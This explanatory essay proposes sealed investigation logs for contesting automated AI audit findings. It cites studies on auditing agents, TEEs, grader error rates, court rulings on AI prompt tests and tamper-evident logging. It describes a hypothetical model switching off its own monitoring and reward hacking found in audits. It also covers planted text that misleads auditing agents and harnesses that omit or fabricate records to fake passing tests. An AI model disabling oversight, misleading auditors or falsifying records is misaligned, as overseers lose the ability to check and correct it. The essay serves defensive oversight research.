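# Sealed investigation logs for contesting the findings of automated AI audits

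## Audits inside a secure environment, and the finding that cannot be checked

A sealed investigation log is an encrypted, tamper-evident record of everything an AI system saw, did and wrote while auditing another AI system. A court or other neutral arbiter opens the log only if the audited party disputes the result. The idea is part of a wider effort to let outsiders check advanced AI without giving them its developers' secrets. But if an audit reveals almost nothing, nobody can check it afterwards, and the log addresses this problem.

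Such an audit involves two parties. The developer is the company or state body whose model, code or records are examined. The overseer is the regulator, treaty partner or audit firm that commissioned the audit and receives the result.

At the leading AI companies, outside audits are still done mainly by people. For three weeks in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Anthropic went further in October 2026 and gave six METR researchers roughly the same access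 as its own employees, though it still withheld customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported. The companies worry that an evaluator could take proprietary information to a rival, and using a software auditor that runs inside a locked machine seems to avoid that risk.

### What an auditing agent does

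An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates a developer's model, code or records. It chooses its own tool calls and tests as it works, unlike a benchmark, which scores a model's answers to a fixed list of questions.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an agent to find behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, that they had deliberately trained into 56 language models. The agent starts with ordinary chat access: it sets the target model's standing instructions, sends messages and follows up over many turns. The researchers then added other tools, one set at a time. One lets the agent write the opening words of the target's reply, which the target must then continue. Others read or alter the numerical activity inside the network. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent must narrow its suspicions to ten guesses. With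 the best tool, at least one guess was right in 58% of runs.

Such agents are already in regular use. Anthropic released a toolbox called Petri in October 2025 and later handed it to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. In Petri, an auditor model simulates scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic has run it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for tendencies such as deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. According to Anthropic, the auditor can invent tools, make up their results, and roll a conversation back to try a different approach.

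Human investigators also turn to AI when there is too much material to read themselves. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts to review, often millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost of having AI read them at roughly $400,000. The team still doubted whether the AI's reports were true.

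### What the secure environment guarantees

A secure environment isolates a computation so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. It is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region of a processor. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains the mechanism for non-specialists. The chip encrypts data on its way to main memory, using keys that no software on the machine can reach, so the machine's owner sees only encrypted data. As the machine starts, the chip also takes a hash of each piece of software that loads, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip then signs these hashes with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The signed statement, called an attestation, shows a remote party exactly which code is running in the secure environment.

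With attestation, two parties who distrust each other can put their secrets into the same machine. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for doing this with benchmark tests. The environment generates a fresh pair of encryption keys and attests to its software and public key together. The developer checks that the attested fingerprint matches the software both sides trust, verifies the manufacturer's signature, and only then encrypts the model with that key and sends it in. The overseer does the same with its test code and test questions. The environment runs the tests and issues a single aggregated result, with an attestation tying it to the hashes of the model, test code and test data, so nobody can later pass it off as another model's result. The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors at 21.7 times the cost of running it on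 a graphics chip (GPU). Its designers expect a version on suitable GPUs to cut the overhead to perhaps five times.

These guarantees depend on trusting the chipmaker, since whoever controls the signing keys could in principle certify false statements. Gloria Z also counts physical tampering as a serious threat in treaty settings, where the audited state keeps the machines in its own buildings. Even a perfect attestation shows only which code ran, not whether it was any good. An overseer can read a benchmark's test code in advance and know what it will do. But the approved code for an auditing agent consists of a language model, its instructions and the software around it, and nobody can tell from these what the agent will try or conclude over thousands of steps.

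Cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust a chipmaker, but it requires far more computing. FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model generated a particular reply, uses about 72 times as much computing per GPU as running the model normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Such proofs also suit exact statements better than the loose questions auditors ask. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, names the absence of known vulnerabilities and compliance with data-handling policies as properties too open-ended to encode easily. A language model inside a TEE can instead inspect the code and give an assessment without the code leaving the TEE.

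### Two secrets, one short answer

The developer brings the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), code and data into the environment, and wants none of them to reach the overseer. The overseer brings its test methods, which it needs to keep from the developer, because a developer who knew the tests in advance could train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. For this reason, Schnabl and colleagues keep the test data confidential as well as the weights.

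Almost any explanation of a result puts one of these secrets at risk. A report that quoted the model's replies or passages of its code would give the overseer information about an unreleased product. If the same report went to the developer instead, it would reveal the probes.

The secure environment therefore releases only a short finding, such as "requirement not met". In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) allows an auditing agent to answer each of the overseer's questions only with true, false, unsure or error. A filter written in ordinary code blocks everything else, including the reasons for an answer. This restriction makes the leak easy to bound. Each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can release at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits. That is too little to transmit a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model's weights. *A system overview for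 near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the same arrangement for treaties between states. The environment produces a disclosure in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. The verifying side relies on the disclosure to be accurate, and the inspected side relies on it to contain nothing beyond what was agreed.

### Six transcripts out of 6,000

Suppose a regulator sends an auditing agent to examine an unreleased model inside a secure environment. One safety requirement is that the model must not switch off the monitoring of its own actions. The agent takes 8,192 steps. In 6,000 of them it runs probes (test conversations with the model), and in the other 2,192 it reads code and training records, runs its tools and writes notes. The only output to leave the environment is a single line stating that the model fails the safety requirement.

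The finding rests on six of the 6,000 transcripts. The developer, whose own tests found no such failure, says that the agent's evidence must be an artefact of the test rather than a product of the model.

The developer could be right. Perhaps the model was reacting to an error that a simulated tool returned but no real system would produce, or perhaps the agent wrote the first words of the six replies itself. But it is equally possible that in those six cases the agent found the conditions that trigger the fault. A fault that appears once in a thousand such situations could still appear every day, because a widely used model might handle that many in a morning.

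An innocent developer cannot rebut the bare finding. It does not know that there are six transcripts, and it cannot point to the faulty tool result because it has no way of learning that there was one. The attestation counts against it, since it confirms that the approved agent examined the right model. A second audit would not settle the matter either. A benchmark gives much the same score on a second run, but an agent may take a different path each time. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools to get a reliable estimate. If a second run finds no problem, the first may have been mistaken, or the second may have missed the question that mattered.

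The same lack of evidence helps a guilty developer. It can call this finding and any later one a malfunction without risk of contradiction, because the overseer has only the one line and no transcripts. Honest and dishonest developers will make the same complaint, so a court can learn nothing from it. The court could fall back on the agent's general error rate, but that rate is weak evidence of whether these six conversations show a real fault. The court is then left with a blanket rule that favours either the agent or the developer.

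Audits by people leave more evidence than audits by AI agents. OpenAI had 61 pages to dispute, and two researchers whom a court could in principle have questioned. In Rowstron's design, the agent's working memory lasts only for the session, so the evidence for its finding is lost unless something records the investigation as it happens.

### The proposal in five steps

The sealed log would preserve that evidence and still keep it from both sides unless a dispute arises.

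1. Record. The harness, which is the ordinary software that runs the agent's model, passes it tool results and carries out its calls, writes down every step. In the example this means all 8,192, including the 5,994 probes on which the finding does not rest.
2. Seal. The secure environment encrypts the record and publishes a commitment, a short hash that fixes the record's content without revealing it. Anyone who later changes the record will produce a mismatch with the published hash.
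3. Hold. Someone keeps the encrypted log, and several parties each keep a key share, one piece of the decryption key. Only a set number of pieces together will open the log, so neither the developer nor the overseer can read it alone.
4. Open. If the developer contests the finding, the holders of the key shares decrypt all or part of the log for the arbiter. Without a dispute the log stays shut.
5. Review. The arbiter examines the evidence in private, hears what each side has to say about it, and decides whether the finding stands.

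The possibility of opening the log also makes a complaint more credible. A developer that believes the test misfired has every reason to ask for a review, which would put the six transcripts in front of a judge, but one that knows its model has the fault has reason to avoid it.

### How much of this exists

Rowstron's prototype, from April 2026, comes closest. At the end of a session it produces a detailed private report and encrypts it so that only the developer can open it, for example to use in court. This helps an innocent developer, but a guilty one can leave the report unopened. In either case, the report lets the developer see every question the overseer asked, which reveals the second of the two secrets. The design also has no arbiter. Rowstron tested it on the public code behind 21 computer-science papers, a much easier target than an unreleased model, and emulated both the secure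 environment and the attestation because the test machine lacked the hardware.

Another open-source prototype from 2026 does run in a real TEE and has an appeals step. The accused party submits further evidence, and a language model inside the environment evaluates it. Again, no outside person or body makes the decision.

As of November 2026, no system in use appears to combine a sealed log with a neutral arbiter. New agreements still rely on human assessors with deep access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible. No reported term covers contested results. In September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for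 an independent external auditor. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test.

Of these arrangements, Anthropic's terms with METR come closest to having a dispute rule. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and Infobae reports that METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This covers disagreements about secrecy, but the reported terms include no rule for who decides if Anthropic and METR disagree about whether a finding is true.

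## How automated findings go wrong, and what the whole record adds

An auditing agent can reach a wrong finding in five main ways. It can misread the evidence. Its grader, a model that scores the test conversations, can mark a harmless reply as a violation. The test can provoke behaviour that the audited model would not show in ordinary use. Text in the audited files can mislead the agent. The agent can also base a finding on a few bad results without saying how many tests it took to get them. With the full log, an arbiter could spot some of these errors by reading a single file, but others would require new tests.

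### Misread evidence

Some of the most detailed error figures come from Rowstron's trial of his Agentic Witnessing prototype. He asked five questions about each of 21 codebases. Two were whether the code implemented the system described in its paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. The other three, which called for more judgement, were whether the code seemed complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. An agent on the overseer's side split these into 23 to 54 smaller questions per codebase, then condensed the replies into a one-word answer to each of the original five.

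As a check, Rowstron gave Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, the same code, papers and questions, and had it compare its own answers with the agent's. It disagreed with 11 of the agent's 105 answers, all on questions that called for judgement. In three of the 11, both tools gave the same one-word answer and differed only in their reasons, so an overseer who saw only the one-word answers would have missed the disagreement.

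The agent appears to have made some false accusations about cryptography. It answered "no" for 14 of the 21 codebases, and Gemini CLI rejected four of those answers. In one case, the agent reported insecure home-made cryptography, but Gemini CLI found that the code used a standard library correctly. In another, the agent raised a security warning about random-number generators that the code used only for sampling in machine learning. With a log, an expert could quickly catch mistakes like these by opening the same file and checking which library it calls.

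Sometimes the agent reads the files correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. For the Sarathi-Serve project, it found no good evidence that the code had produced the published results, because the experiment scripts and data were missing. Its explanation mentioned that the paper pointed readers to a different branch, or version, of the code. A developer told only "no" could not have known to reply that the agent had checked the wrong branch.

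Rowstron then repeated the audits, giving the overseer's agent a wrong paper for each codebase. The system passed the main part of this test, answering "no" to both questions about the paper in all 21 cases. But 18 of the 63 answers that called for judgement changed, although the code was the same. For five codebases, the verdict on the cryptography flipped between "yes" and "no". The wrong papers may have influenced some of these changes, so the figure doesn't measure randomness alone. Rowstron thought most of the changed answers had been borderline, and suggested reporting probabilities instead of a single word.

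These figures are rough because Rowstron did not check every answer by hand, and Gemini CLI may have been wrong in some of the disputes. He also emulated the secure hardware, so the trial tested the agent's judgement but not the hardware's protection. The agent's model ran on an outside provider's servers, because the smaller models that fit inside a secure environment perform worse. An audit run entirely inside a secure environment might therefore make more errors.

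The 94 answers on which the tools agreed are also weaker support than they seem, since both tools apparently ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey statistics to show why. If *n* reviewers make errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers count as 2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.3, and even an unlimited number would never count as more than two. Rowstron's trial did not measure the correlation between his two tools.

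### Missed faults and false accusations

Auditing a model's behaviour is harder than auditing code, because the auditor has to find the situation in which a fault appears. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

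That figure, like the 58% success rate in AuditBench, measures how often an agent finds a fault that exists. A developer who disputes a finding needs to know how often an agent reports a fault that does not exist. AuditBench cannot supply that rate for a sound model, because Sheshadri and colleagues gave every model a hidden behaviour. AuditBench also counts a run as a success if one guess in ten is right, so a successful run may contain nine false suspicions. That is acceptable for researchers looking for leads, but a regulator could not treat all ten guesses as findings.

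The same experiments revealed what Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can surface the right explanation without the agent using it well. A full log would show this, since it would contain both the tool's output and the agent's next step. But a developer has no reason to contest an audit that missed a fault in its model, so under the basic scheme nobody would open the log.

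### Faulty graders

An agent that runs thousands of conversations usually leaves the scoring to another model. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), this judge model also picks out the most concerning transcripts for people to read. *Petri* reports a first demonstration on 14 models with 111 starting instructions, which makes 1,554 combinations. The ranking saves people from reading all of those, but it brings the judge's worst mistakes to the top along with the worst behaviour.

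Grading errors are fairly easy to correct if the log keeps the conversations as well as the scores. A person can read the six transcripts in the running example, or a different model can regrade all 6,000. Adding more models of a similar kind helps less. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judge models from seven families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. Reading the transcripts also won't resolve every dispute. People may disagree about whether a warm reply counts as flattery, and the log can't show how the requirement should be interpreted.

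The error may also lie in the test rather than the grading. Anthropic built another agent that writes evaluations, and reported that 88% of them measured what they should. A model can fail a test that measures the wrong thing every time without having the fault the test is supposed to detect. An arbiter could discover this from the log only if the log included the test's instructions and scoring rules.

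### Behaviour that the test provokes

In the example, the developer argues that the audit itself caused the failure. Simulated tests do often look artificial. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied Petri audits for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Its "realism win rate" reflects how hard it is to tell an audit transcript from a real interaction. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

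However, the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This weakens a developer's claim that an artificial setting caused every failure, at least for reward hacking. An artificial setting can also hide faults, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make such recognition less likely, along with 70 new scenarios.

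A log can show that a simulated tool returned an impossible result, or that the agent wrote the opening words of the model's reply, but not what the model would have done without that flaw. The audited model may have written that it suspected a test, but a model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain why it acted. To find out, someone has to correct the suspected flaw in the recorded conversation and rerun it several times. If the model still switches off its monitoring, the developer's explanation becomes much less plausible.

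### Text that misleads the agent

An auditing agent has to read the developer's files, and those files can contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. A dishonest developer could plant such text to obtain a clean result. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep this text from the agent, so his design aims to preserve evidence of the attempt. The developer fixes a hash of every file before the audit begins and therefore cannot adapt the text to what the agent does. Everything the agent reads goes into a record that both sides sign. The overseer can also ask the agent whether it detects signs of manipulation.

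If a developer plants text that misleads the auditing agent, a full log would contain that text and show how the agent's behaviour changed after reading it. But a developer who has passed the audit will not ask for a review, so the evidence will stay sealed if only the developer can have the log opened. Rowstron leaves this case to legal or contractual remedies once someone becomes suspicious. That requires someone other than the developer to be able to ask for the log to be opened.

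### Six flags in 6,000 probes

Even when every reported transcript is genuine, it can mislead if nobody knows how many others there were. Suppose that the grader in the example wrongly flags one harmless conversation in every thousand, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This rate is only an illustration. If the model has no fault at all, the expected number of false flags in 6,000 probes is

6,000 × 0.001 = 6.

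The regulator has six bad transcripts, which is the average number this grader would produce from a sound model. If the grader's mistakes are independent, a sound model has about a 55% chance of getting six or more flags.

Now suppose the agent ran only 20 probes and the grader flagged six. The expected number of false flags is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. The chance that a sound model would get six false flags is about one in 26 trillion, so the grader's ordinary error rate cannot explain the result. The two cases differ in the total number of probes, even though the six transcripts might be word for word the same.

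An arbiter can use the denominator to judge how far to trust the grader, but not to decide the case, because a real fault that appears once in a thousand conversations would also produce about six correct flags in 6,000 probes. Someone still has to read the six transcripts, or have a sufficiently different grader score them, to check whether the model switched off its monitoring.

The two sides may also disagree about which denominator to use. Perhaps only 100 of the 6,000 probes gave the model any opportunity to switch off its monitoring, while the rest tested for flattery or deception. The developer would argue that six false flags are unremarkable in 6,000 probes, and the overseer would reply that six in 100 have a probability of about one in a billion. The overseer's figure is better if all six flags came from those 100 probes, but nobody can check this without a record of what each probe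 tested. The probability also depends on whether the grader's mistakes are independent. An agent that gets one false flag may try many variations on the same conversation, and the grader may repeat its mistake on each of them.

A complete log of one session can still leave out other sessions. If an overseer runs 16 sessions of 6,000 probes each on a sound model, using the same grader, and reports only the worst, there is about a three in four chance that the reported session contains at least ten false flags. Its log would be accurate and complete but would not show that the overseer had discarded the other 15 sessions.

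Ghanem and Al-Bander draw the same distinction between a record's integrity and its coverage. They describe a system that hashed material at 3,413 public addresses. Its operators had to exclude 82 addresses because the system might have read only part of the material. In 74 of those, it had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of a cut-off page is valid, and anyone can sign and seal it, but it proves nothing about the missing part. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what was left out. They also want audit reports to give the auditor's rate of false flags wherever someone has measured it.

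### Why courts first protected the failed tests

Courts in California have already dealt with the denominator problem in copyright cases against AI companies. The roles were reversed in those cases, since the AI companies wanted to see all the tests behind the accusations and their opponents held the records.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books. To their complaint, they attached prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise the books and the accurate summaries it gave. OpenAI asked for all their tests, including those that did not support the claim. It complained that the authors had offered only "cherry-picked results", Bloomberg Law reported. In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman sided with OpenAI. The authors had suggested that OpenAI could run its own tests, but according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), he considered it impossible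 to replicate theirs without the exact prompts and account settings.

In August 2024, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled Illman. She relied on the American protection for work product, meaning material that a party prepares for litigation. As Inside Class Actions explains, the other side can obtain factual work product if it has a substantial need and cannot get an equivalent without undue hardship. Work product that reveals a lawyer's opinions has almost absolute protection. Illman had treated the failed tests as facts. Martínez-Olguín held that the prompts revealed lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT, because lawyers had written them. The authors could withhold the failed tests, but according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), they had to disclose the prompts and outputs behind the successful tests in their complaint.

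The issue came up again when Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics that its model Claude had reproduced. The publishers handed over 4,659 records of prompts and outputs they had relied on, and Anthropic asked for the rest. It argued that the publishers could not claim Claude produced lyrics easily if each success had taken hundreds of failed attempts. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused the request in an order of 23 May 2025 (*Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

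She agreed with the *Tremblay* decision that the unused prompts were work product. She also accepted that the publishers had given up some of their protection by relying on the successful prompts, since a party may not use material to support its case while shielding that same material from disclosure. But the law allows disclosure only as far as needed to remove an unfair advantage, and at that early stage it was unclear how the publishers would try to prove that Claude produced lyrics easily. She therefore left Anthropic free to make a narrower request later.

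The same order required Anthropic to produce five million randomly selected pairs of user prompts and Claude's outputs, which gave the publishers a denominator for the relevant records they found. Van Keulen based that number on an expected six relevant records in every 100,000, a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of about 11.3%. The sample should therefore contain about 300 relevant records, give or take 34.

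### Why planned use as evidence changed the answer

By the autumn of 2025, it was clearer that the publishers wanted to show that Claude's guardrails, the safeguards meant to stop it from reproducing lyrics, did not work. Part of their evidence was that their investigators had still obtained lyrics after Anthropic introduced the guardrails. The judge now ordered the publishers to disclose some numbers. *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic that it should be allowed* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that these included how many prompts had produced lyrics and how many had triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed. Anthropic could not question witnesses about the numbers in depositions.

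On 18 December she went further and ordered the publishers to produce every prompt that investigators and client witnesses had submitted after the lawsuit began, along with the outputs. The publishers had said that their investigators would testify to using prompts that anyone could have written. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), she found that Anthropic could not cross-examine them effectively without seeing the prompts that had failed as well as those that had worked. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) notes that the order covered prompts that lawyers had written and given to the investigators. Prompts that lawyers had written but never gave to a testifying witness stayed protected, according to Cox and Dabdoub's *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking’* (2026).

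For the tests before the lawsuit, she allowed Anthropic only the statistics. The publishers intended to use those tests mainly to show ease of use and wilful infringement, and she thought the wording of the failed prompts mattered less for that purpose. She also ordered a more detailed breakdown of results across the investigations and the five-million-record sample, separating positive results, disputed results, guardrail responses and other outputs that did not infringe. In her words, a party "supplying the numerator" had to let its opponent discover the denominator.

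These orders concern evidence in American copyright suits and do not bind a regulator or a treaty body, but their reasoning also fits an automated audit. In May the judge protected the unused tests partly because nobody yet knew what the publishers would try to prove with their tests. An overseer runs an auditing agent to rely on its results, so this uncertainty does not arise. The overseer still has a legitimate interest in keeping its methods secret, much as the lawyers who wrote the prompts did.

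The December order also suggests how much of a log an arbiter might need. If the finding is only that the model can switch off its monitoring, the six transcripts and the counts may be enough. If the overseer claims that the model does so readily, the developer has a strong argument for access to the failed attempts. Cox and Dabdoub warn that anyone who plans to use AI tests as evidence should be able to show who ran the prompts and whether the failures were preserved. A harness that records every step would help an overseer do this.

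### The attribution problem

Even a complete record may not show what caused a discrepancy. In Rowstron's design, the agent checks each file against the hash the developer provided at the start, and the audit stops with an error if the two do not match. The developer may have altered the file to hide something, but a hardware fault or software bug could produce the same mismatch. Researchers who design verification for AI treaties call this the attribution problem.

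The six transcripts in the running example raise the same problem. The log can make some explanations less likely, for instance by showing that the simulated tool worked normally, but it does not identify the cause.

Excusing every discrepancy as a malfunction weakens deterrence, but treating every bug as cheating will soon destroy the agreement between the two sides. They therefore need to test the system together before relying on it, to learn which false alarms it tends to produce and why. They also need to agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a decision on whether the discrepancy was a technical error or deliberate cheating.

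They should also set a limit on the number of unexplained faults. Each fault that someone triggers on purpose can carry one bit of secret information out of the secure environment, so a high fault rate is a reason to investigate even if each fault looks accidental.

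## What the log has to record

An arbiter has to reconstruct the steps that produced the six transcripts to decide whether they came from a faulty test or a faulty model. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks lose credibility when they report only whether an agent passed or failed. Solozobov (2026) adds in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* that two evaluations with the same result can rest on very different evidence, and proposes a score for how well an outsider could reconstruct each run. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that a harness can return a correct, harmless answer after a run that used resources without permission. Likewise, a one-line finding would not reveal that an auditing agent had read files outside the agreed scope.

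### The fields of one entry

The harness writes one entry for each step. Suppose step 4,117 is one of the six probes in which the model seemed to switch off its monitoring. Its entry needs the following fields.

| Field | Content | Why an arbiter needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and time | Position in the run, start and end time | To see gaps, and what the agent knew when it drew a conclusion |
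| Prompt | Everything the model received, including any opening words the agent wrote for the reply | To see whether the agent itself wrote the failure |
| Model version | A hash of the weights | To confirm which model replied |
| Harness version | A hash of the code and its settings | To check for known bugs |
| Sampling settings and seed | The temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the number that starts the random choices | To run the step again |
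| Tool call | The tool's name and exact arguments | To see what the agent asked for |
| Returned data | The full result, or a hash if someone else must keep the original | To spot an impossible error from a simulated tool |
| Output | The complete reply, even if the harness rejected it | To check the grade against the words |

The prompt field has to hold the exact text the model received. Many harnesses shorten or summarise old messages once a conversation grows too long, so a cleaned-up transcript may differ from what the model received.

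A model's name is weaker evidence of which model ran than a hash of its weights. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) describes a study that used a commercial model as a judge. The researchers recorded both the name they requested and the name the provider returned, because the provider's name for the model could change between calls. An auditing agent that relies on an outside provider, as Rowstron's did, can do little better than record these names. Inside a secure environment, the harness can hash the weights.

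Logs of tool calls often leave out the arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard for AI agents requires logs to name each action but not to include details such as an email's recipient. In the running example, an entry that said only "ran a probe", without the arguments, would be useless.

For returned data, a hash is enough when the developer holds the original file and has to keep it. The developer can produce the file in a dispute, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. Checking only the file's length would be much weaker. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a monitoring system that found new hashes for 298 web pages, of which 294 had the same number of bytes as before. But a hash cannot restore a file that the developer has deleted, and nobody else has a copy of the model's replies to the probes, so the log must contain those replies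 in full.

### What to fix before the first step

An overseer that chooses the pass mark after seeing six flags can set it at five to ensure a failing result. Zhao therefore wants four things settled before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that will decide the outcome and who writes each one, and the decision rule. In the running example, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as switching off the monitoring, which probes give the model a chance to do it, and how many confirmed failures amount to "requirement not met".

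Zhao's decision rule has three results. A claim that every action followed a policy is contradicted if the records show one violation. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records cover every relevant action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a company has lost an hour of its approval log in a storage migration. An email from that hour has no recorded approval, but Zhao does not count this as a violation, since someone may have approved it.

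Under this rule, a clean finding needs a more complete log than a finding of failure, because a missing entry could contain the only violation. A finding of failure can rest on a single transcript if it shows a violation beyond doubt. If the evidence is a flag from a fallible grader, the arbiter also needs the full count of probes.

In Rowstron's design, the developer signs a list of file hashes and a ticket before the audit. The ticket contains a one-time random number, the date and time, and limits on the audit, such as 40 questions from the overseer and 50 tool calls per question. Recording the limits lets an arbiter see whether the agent stopped because it had finished or because it had used up its calls.

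The test criteria need the same protection as the files. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a system that issues a receipt tying a passing verdict to the version of the audited project, the version of the rulebook used and a hash of all the auditor's findings. For an audit of a model's behaviour, the overseer should also commit in advance to the grader's instructions, the code of the simulated tools and the number of sessions it will run. Otherwise it could run 16 sessions and report only the worst one.

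### Completeness and the 28 false records

Logs are usually protected with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous entry so that later changes can be detected. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain kept by the harness flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification every time, because a hash chain can only test whether anyone changed the records after aider wrote them, and nobody had.

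A separate process that aider did not control produced the outside log, which the researchers call a ledger. The ledger recorded every request to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with aider's record mechanically in both directions, which caught all 28. They classed anything missing from aider's record as an omission and anything found only in that record as a fabrication.

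The test was easy because the researchers knew what was false. They then tried 84 runs with a different company's model and fixed every comparison rule in advance. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set, the ledger exposed 109 of 115 alterations, but the false-alarm rate is harder to interpret because it depended on exceptions added later. The check flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, and only one after they added more.

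The ledger also exposed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with the new model.

Accidental omissions like this are a greater worry for a sealed log than deliberate ones. Both sides can inspect the harness's code before the audit, and attestation shows that the same code ran, so it would be hard to use a deliberately dishonest harness undetected. But SWE-agent lost part of the record while running exactly as released, and an attestation would have correctly confirmed that the approved code was running. If a similar bug dropped 3,000 harmless probes from the running example, the model would appear to fail twice as often as it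 did.

Careful reading would not reliably reveal a missing reply. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether aider's records were faithful. One judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. The other judged 8 of the 14 to be unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. In a separate test with a range of small alterations, groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones.

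Zhao proves that a cleverer reader could not solve the problem. Suppose a log contains steps *a* and *b*, both of which complied with the policy. These may have been the only steps, or there may have been a third, *c*, which broke the policy and which the log's writer left out. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict. If the verdict is that the claim of compliance is supported, it is wrong in the second case. Signing the log or leaving its hash with an outsider does not help, because *c* was never in the log.

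Dai and colleagues tested tasks of at most seven minutes, far shorter than an audit of 8,192 steps.

### Where to record

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent (the harness). The harness still has to keep the main log, because only it can record when it shortened a prompt, retried a failed call or rejected a reply. But checking that log requires a second record, which can be made in several places.

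One place to keep a record is the tool interface, where the agent requests the developer's files. In Rowstron's design, the developer's server lets the agent read a file, list files or search. Both sides add each request and result to a running hash and sign it, so neither can change that part of the record alone. However, the agent's exchanges with its own language model do not pass through this interface. The developer also sees every request, which may be acceptable in an audit of source code but would reveal the overseer's probes in behavioural tests. If the EU used its power to have a developer's logging switched off, there would be no such second record.

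A separate recorder inside the secure environment would avoid this leak. It would be a small program between the harness and everything the harness uses, including the auditing model, the audited model and the tools. The harness must not be able to bypass it. Dai and colleagues enforced this by giving the harness a single network exit, through the recorder, and no access to the recorder's database. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

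The log has to record more than the conversations with the model. In another experiment, the researchers altered a harness so that it changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the logged conversation contained the false result. But the log had also recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

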